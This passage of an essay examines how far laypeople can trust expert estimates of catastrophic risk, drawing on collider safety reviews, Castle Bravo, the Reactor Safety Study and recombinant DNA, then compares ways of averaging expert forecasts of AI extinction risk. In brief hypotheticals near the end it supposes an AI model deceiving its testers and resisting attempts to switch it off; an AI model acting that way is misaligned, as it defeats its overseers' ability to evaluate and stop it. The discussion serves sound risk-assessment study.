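| Supernova rate, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

Kent doubts that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also compares the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, under which a risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million per year. By the same standard, a risk of killing everyone on Earth would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

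The claim about 500 million years was wrong, because at the main supernova bound the chance of destroying the Earth during that period would be about 63%. The Brookhaven panel had made a similar mistake in the first version of its report, which described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The panel withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, but he understands that the US government had already authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of that version.

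A layperson in 1999 had good reason to believe that the danger was remote, because the theoretical arguments were strong. Most critics who examined the reviews over the next few years agreed. But she had little reason to trust any particular numerical estimate of the risk, and no reason to let particle physicists decide how much risk was acceptable.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert who calculates a tiny risk is assuming that her own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much that assumption can matter. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

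*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate of the risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

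Calculating an even smaller risk would barely lower the reader's total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. If the reader replaces one in a billion with that number, her total is still one in a million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in an argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Kent's own paper accidentally stated the Brookhaven panel's most cautious bound as twice its actual value,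 and he corrected the error only in 2015.

Experts can also overlook ordinary mistakes. According to Johnson, before the Cassini spacecraft flew past Earth in 1999 carrying plutonium, NASA put the chance that a software error would send it off course at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English instead of metric units.

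The weak point in the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed, because Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what value to give it. That risk could still be low, since a faulty proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge fall down. If the reader thinks the risk would be only one in a million even with a flawed argument, her total drops to about two in a billion. The formula doesn't supply the right value, but it shows her what to ask about.

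The correction barely changes a large estimate such as 10%, but it can matter for a small one. Suppose someone accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI, but thinks there is a 5% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.38% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.86%, more than double the original figure.

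### CERN's successive arguments

One remedy is to have several arguments that don't fail together. CERN came to need them for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 1999 the Brookhaven panel had dismissed the risk of black holes, arguing that gravity between particles is far too weak to form them. Theorists then suggested that space might have extra dimensions, in which case gravity could be strong enough to form them at the LHC, so the panel's argument no longer covered every serious theory.

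Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) gave further reasons to think the collisions were safe in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Theory predicts that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, though nobody has observed this. If they didn't evaporate, they should carry an electric charge, and charged ones created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without doing visible harm. If they were stable and uncharged, cosmic rays would also have created them in very dense stars, and those stars would not have survived as long as astronomers observe.

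If three arguments each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million. Arguments from the same physicists are unlikely to be fully independent, but someone would still have to find a flaw in each.

Experiments also partly tested the safety argument. The particles produced at RHIC fitted a simple model, under which the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. This is much better evidence than both machines having run without destroying the Earth, because it tests a step in the argument.

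### Castle Bravo

In the collider cases, critics found flaws in the safety arguments but no sign of danger. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos, however, underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, according to Ord and colleagues, but the yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

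The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium and a much larger blast than they expected. The designers were excellent physicists working on a problem in their own field, and they knew that lives depended on the answer.

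Scientists at the same laboratory had been right about a far greater danger when they concluded that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Kent finds their analysis of the physics convincing, but not the risk estimate later attached to it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first tests if the risk had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

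A layperson couldn't have questioned the assumption about lithium-7, because the work was secret. If she had learned the predicted yield, her best reason for doubting it would have been that the Americans had never exploded a hydrogen bomb with this fuel. The designers' range covered the outcomes they expected if their model was right, and a model of a new design is especially likely to leave something out.

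### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had a little more experience to work with, but not enough to measure the risk of a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) notes that American reactors of the relevant kinds had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. Even if the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none in 200.

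Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of 60 people who calculated the risk of a core melt by analysing a reactor's parts. They traced how an accident could begin, worked out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to melt, and combined the probabilities. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and allowed for a factor-of-five error in their probabilities in either direction.

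This method can give badly wrong results when one event disables several safety systems. In a simplified example with invented figures, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps has a 1-in-100 chance of failing. If the pumps fail independently, the core melts once in ten million years. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a fire or flood disables both pumps, the risk is about eleven times as high.

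In 1977 the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), but found that the study team had handled such shared failures inadequately. The team had also left out operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, and including it would have lowered the estimate. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. They also called the study "inscrutable", because readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish.

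Defenders of the study agreed that it understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's risk figures were probably 12 times too high and at most about four times too low. But it also concludes that the error bars were 13 times too narrow.

The later record suggests that the original estimate of one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years was too low, at least for the world as a whole. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five such accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three damaged reactors can count as one accident or three. The estimate implied fewer than one accident over that period, so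 the actual rate was four to ten times the estimate. Had the estimate been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been at most about 4%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because the 1975 study covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. The United States has had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years, and at the study's estimated rate the chance of at least one was roughly one in five. Reactors have also changed since the study, so the later record isn't a clean test of its estimate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that costly accidents per reactor became less frequent after the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl.

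The study was better at identifying causes. It found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators had not changed their priorities accordingly. Six months later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had also doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes added little to the risk. An earthquake and the tsunami it triggered later caused the Fukushima disaster.

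A layperson in 1978 could reasonably have taken one in 20,000 as a rough central estimate of a reactor's chance of a core melt each year, and allowed for an error of at least a factor of ten either way. For 100 American reactors, that meant anything from one core melt every 20 years to one every 2,000 years.

### Recombinant DNA

Experts have also warned of dangers that didn't materialise. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most work could continue with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria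 too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Researchers have since carried out enormous numbers of these experiments, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of bacterium they feared. The precautions make it hard to tell whether this was a false alarm. Suppose one biologist put the chance of a serious accident at 20% without precautions and 1% with them, while another put it at 0.1% either way. If laboratories take the precautions and no accident happens, the odds that the second biologist is right rather than the first rise by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

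Better evidence came from testing the feared mechanism. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, and years of work under lighter precautions then provided a more direct test. In the example, an accident-free record without precautions would multiply the odds by 0.999/0.80, or about 1.25.

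In 1975 a layperson had good reason to support temporary precautions, but not to expect an epidemic. The biologists were asking for limits on their own work, so by Goldman's test of interests and biases, their warning deserved more trust than a promise that the work was safe. However, their sincerity did not show how large the danger was.

### Who checked the experts

Across these cases, experts made mistakes in both directions, so no simple rule would correct them. Doubling every estimate of danger would have improved the estimate for Castle Bravo and worsened the one for recombinant DNA. Knowing who could inspect the experts' reasoning would have been more useful. Outsiders found the gaps in the collider reviews because the reasoning was published, but nobody outside the weapons programme could inspect the reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. Publication wasn't enough for the *Reactor Safety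 Study*, since few people could follow it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in 1979 that reviewers had found cases in which the study evaded or ignored cogent criticism.

Reviewers who belong to a project may also know which answer their employer needs. According to Johnson, Robert Jaffe, a member of the Brookhaven panel, called the safety question "absurd" before the panel had finished. He said the director had felt obliged to take it seriously because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, the 2003 CERN review by Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, had only one CERN employee among its six authors, while the 2008 review had four among its five.

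Both CERN reviews reached the same conclusion, so there is no sign that employment changed the answer. At Brookhaven, it more likely affected how the panel presented weak numbers. Excluding everyone with a connection would rule out most people able to check the physics, and Kent himself had support from CERN while writing his criticism. He recommends agreeing on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment and including experts who have no stake in it. Ord and colleagues suggest appointing a second team to argue that the danger is real. Either measure would have made it harder to call a 1-in-10,000 bound comfortable.

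### Mistakes that leave no witnesses

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument had overlooked survivorship bias. Even if collisions regularly destroyed planets, anyone able to study the question would live on one that happened to survive. The same bias makes humanity's long history weak evidence of safety.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often disasters destroy planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so the disasters must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, although Ord and colleagues note that the estimate depends on a complicated model of when planets form.

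The same problem affects the record of expert judgement. Imagine 100 civilisations whose experts each approve five experiments, and suppose that each approval has a 10% chance of being a fatal mistake. About 59 civilisations survive all five. Historians in each surviving civilisation would find that their experts had been right all five times, whether the chance of a fatal mistake was 1%, 10% or 50%. Humanity's survival after the first atomic test and two large colliders is therefore very weak evidence of how reliable physicists are when they rule out the end of the world. Errors that most people survive stay in the record, so Castle Bravo and the reactor accidents are much better evidence of how often experts overlook something important.

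## How to combine experts who disagree

When informed people's estimates of the same risk range from almost zero to near certainty, most of them must be far off. Hanania reproduces a chart of experts' 2022 estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. They run from 0.1% to 100%, and about as many fall between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. If answers are spread that evenly, only about a fifth can be within a factor of two of the right figure, whatever it is.

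When experts disagree, the average of their estimates might still be close to the truth. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that visitors to a livestock fair had guessed the weight of a slaughtered animal, and that the middle guess was almost exactly right because the high and low guesses had balanced out. Combining guesses this way works only if people know something about the subject and don't all err in the same direction. The mathematician Roger Cooke notes in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) that many visitors to such fairs were butchers and farmers. Galton could also weigh the animal to check the result, but nobody can check estimates of extinction risk that way, so the choice of how to combine them rests on assumptions about how the experts erred.

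### Three averages of the same five answers

Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.2% and the median is 5%. A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so that 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying the five experts' odds together and taking the fifth root gives their geometric mean,

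(*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃ × *o*₄ × *o*₅)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042

which converts back to a probability of about 4.0%.

The reason for using odds is that the geometric mean of experts' probabilities can give chances that don't add up to 100%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) includes a pair of numbers that shows this. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is about 10% for the event happening and also about 10% for it not happening. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for both.

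The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. High answers dominate it, and the expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of the 15.2 percentage points. Using the median means assuming that experts are as likely to be too high as too low, and ignoring how far apart they are. Using the geometric mean of odds means assuming that experts' odds are off by a multiple, so if the truth is 5%, an answer of 1% is as far off as an answer of about 22%.

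The table shows what happens when one of the five changes her answer.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0% | 15.2% | 5% | 0% |

A single answer of zero barely affects the mean, but it makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever everyone else answers. Some ESPAI respondents do answer 0%, so analysts using the geometric mean would have to replace the zeros with a small number of their choosing. If 5% of the answers were zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of 0.1% would cut the combined odds by about 30%.

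An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts revise their answers for new evidence before anyone combines them or an analyst revises the combined figure afterwards. Statisticians call this property being externally Bayesian. Suppose all five experts learn of evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The combined figure rises to 11.2% either way. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, revising before combining gives 27% and revising afterwards gives 35%.

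All three methods are averages, so they don't combine independent evidence. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and two doctors run different, independent tests. Each doctor concludes from her own test alone that the chance is 80%. All three averages are also 80%, but the chance given both tests is 94%, because each test multiplies the odds by four. AI researchers mostly argue from the same public evidence, so this problem matters less when combining their estimates.

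The choice of average can determine policy. The hypothetical moratorium discussed earlier was worth imposing only if the risk was above 10%. A government would impose it if it used the mean of these five answers, but not if it used either of the other averages. Similarly, a journalist could report the risk from ESPAI's December 2024 round as 10%, using the median, or 18%, using the mean. Readers can't tell from a headline about what "the average expert" thinks which average was used.

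### How many opinions a survey contains

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how reliable a majority can be. If 101 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. And if 100 of the judges copy the other one, the majority is right as often as that one judge.

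Real experts are somewhere between independence and copying. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two experts, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If all *n* experts are equally accurate, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or disempowerment. If *r* is 0.1, they amount to about ten independent opinions. Inviting more people would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is ten.

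Correlation between experts' errors makes a large difference to how far their average can be trusted. Answers to the general version of the question have had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If 1,489 answers varied as much, their mean would typically miss by about 0.6 points with independent errors, but by nearly 8 with a correlation of 0.1. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers about when machines will outdo people at every task. They note that the confidence interval for the forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more researchers had answered, even though the researchers' predictions had not converged. Such an interval shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, which could still be wrong.

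The spread of the answers doesn't reveal the correlation either. If everyone's estimate is ten points too high for the same reason, the answers are just as far apart. Researchers can measure *r* only on questions whose answers they know. Cooke did so for 40 panels of specialists, who had given a probability distribution for each quantity. He noted where the true value fell within each expert's distribution, and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. At that level, 1,489 people amount to fewer than three independent opinions. The panels dealt with subjects such as volcanoes and infections, so the figure may not apply to AI, but it suggests that 0.1 is not a pessimistic guess for *r*.

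*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) reproduces the results of a 2018 study in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 test questions. On one question, the true value was at or above the top of the 90% range for 18 of the 20 experts. Averaging their answers would not have corrected this shared error.

Cooke points out that experts on a panel tend to have similar training, read the same literature and know one another. AI researchers also see one another's published estimates, including the medians from earlier surveys, and nearly all work in a field that gains money and prestige if people believe AI will be powerful. Any of these influences could bias most of their answers in the same direction. Most mathematical methods for combining experts nevertheless assume that they are independent (Wilson 2017, *An investigation of dependence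 in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*).

Cooke found that larger panels did not make smaller errors on average, partly because a few enormous mistakes dominated the averages, including one forecast that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred million. Cooke's advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". In panels that were accurate overall, the experts who agreed with their colleagues about which values were plausible tended to be the better ones, but in inaccurate panels the dissenters did better. Someone who doesn't already know whether a panel is accurate therefore learns little from its members' agreement.

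### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the 1980s, Cooke developed the classical model, a method for finding the better experts. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Each expert answers the questions that matter, plus about ten test questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Each answer consists of a middle estimate and a range that the expert is 90% sure contains the true value.

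The analysts then give each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. A calibrated person giving 90% ranges has only about a one-in-110,000 chance of missing seven or more answers out of ten, so an expert who misses that many scores close to zero. The second, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can capture the true answer with a wide enough range, such as predicting that a glacier will lose between 0% and 100% of its ice.

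An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her accuracy and informativeness scores, but is zero if her accuracy score is below a cutoff. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, while another gives much narrower ranges and scores 0.005 and 2. Their products are 0.5 and 0.01, so the first gets 98% of the weight. In about a third of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, one expert got all the weight.

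Most experts do badly on the test questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies conducted since 2006. Only 133 of the 516 experts (26%) passed a standard test of statistical accuracy that about 95% of calibrated people should pass. Nane and Cooke plot 6,761 forecasts from these studies and find that true values cluster at the far ends of experts' ranges, as they do when people are overconfident. In the ice-sheet study, which they report in full, at least 40% of the true values fell outside the experts' 90% ranges, instead of the expected 10%.

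Weighting experts would be pointless if these differences between them were only luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which removes any lasting difference in skill. The real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas only two or three would be expected if skill made no difference.

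A harder test is whether weights based on some questions improve the answers to others. For a study with ten test questions, the researchers set the weights using eight, scored the combined forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies when forecasts were scored by accuracy multiplied by informativeness.

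The advantage of performance-based weights over equal weights came entirely from narrower ranges. Equal weights were more statistically accurate, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for much more informative forecasts. That seems reasonable for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of how fast a pipe corrodes, but a reader assessing a possible catastrophe, where overconfidence is the main worry, might prefer the wider and better-calibrated answer.

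Critics have also questioned whether the method works on new questions. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tried to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same procedure and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

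Colson and Cooke reply that this procedure is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight. If an analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. Their combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a question always favours the experts who got it wrong. This is a good reply to Clemen, but most of the evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who score the method by the quantities it was designed to maximise.

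Averaging experts' whole probability distributions provides some of the benefit of performance weighting, even when every expert gets equal weight. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging their whole distributions keeps both possibilities. In the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that a simple average of the experts' middle estimates was about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted combination. Combining whole distributions with equal weights achieved about half of that improvement.

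### Test questions for extinction risk

ESPAI does not test its respondents in this way, and Cooke and colleagues advise against using mass questionnaires to quantify uncertainty. To apply their method to extinction from AI, an organiser would need test questions from the experts' field. These needn't be about physical measurements, since some of the 49 studies dealt with geopolitics and political violence.

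For the technical steps, experts could give 90% ranges, before a company releases a new model, for how often the model will deceive its testers or how long a task it can finish without help. For the political steps, they could estimate how many serious incidents companies will report next year, or how many months a government will take to respond to one. The true answers would be known soon enough to set the experts' weights, and a researcher might earn a high weight on the technical questions and a low one on the political questions.

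No test question resembles the final step, in which a loss of control either kills everyone or doesn't. Volcanologists can be tested on the same kind of volcano they are asked to forecast, but a good record on questions about laboratory incidents is only distantly related to judging the risk of extinction. An expert's ranges for ordinary quantities also don't show whether they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. In the 2022 tournament, the more accurate forecasters gave about the same estimates of long-run risk as the rest. If that holds generally, weighting experts by their test performance would barely change the combined estimate. Test questions could still identify experts who are badly overconfident about the parts of the subject that can be checked.

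### When to keep the answers separate

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that analysts should show strongly divided opinions separately instead of averaging them. He also warns that expert elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research, and that people should use it only when the best available research doesn't tell them enough to make a decision that can't wait.

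Keeping experts' answers separate makes the most sense when they disagree about how the world works. Suppose the expert who says 0.1% thinks people will be able to switch off any AI system, and the one who says 50% thinks they won't. The mean of their answers, about 25%, is a view that neither holds. It also doesn't show what would change their minds. If a system resisted every attempt to switch it off, the first expert might raise her estimate a hundredfold, while the second expert's would hardly change.

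Separate answers can also be more useful to an official than an average. The safety inspections in the earlier example were worth their cost at any risk above 0.1%. Four of the five experts' estimates justify them, and at the fifth's they break even, so the official can approve them without settling the dispute. The moratorium has a threshold of 10%, which two experts' estimates meet and three do not. Her decision on the moratorium therefore depends on which experts are right, and an average of 15.2% or 4.0% would have hidden that from her.

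Summaries can hide disagreement even without averaging. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, reports that experts often differ more widely than official risk assessments suggest. Its participants also complained that they couldn't answer "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", and had to choose "very low confidence" instead. Averaging everyone's percentages in a survey creates a similar problem, because a guess counts as much as an estimate from someone who has studied the question for years.

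The objection to Morgan's view is that the official still has to decide about the moratorium. If she sees five numbers and no average, she will probably weigh them in her head and may favour the expert who agrees with her. A published average at least lets other people criticise the method. Analysts can meet this objection by publishing the separate answers with more than one average and saying what each average assumes.

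A large survey would have to group answers by the reasons behind them, because a list of 1,489 individual answers would be little use to readers. ESPAI could do this if it also asked for the probability of each separate step, which would show where respondents near 0% and those near 50% disagree.
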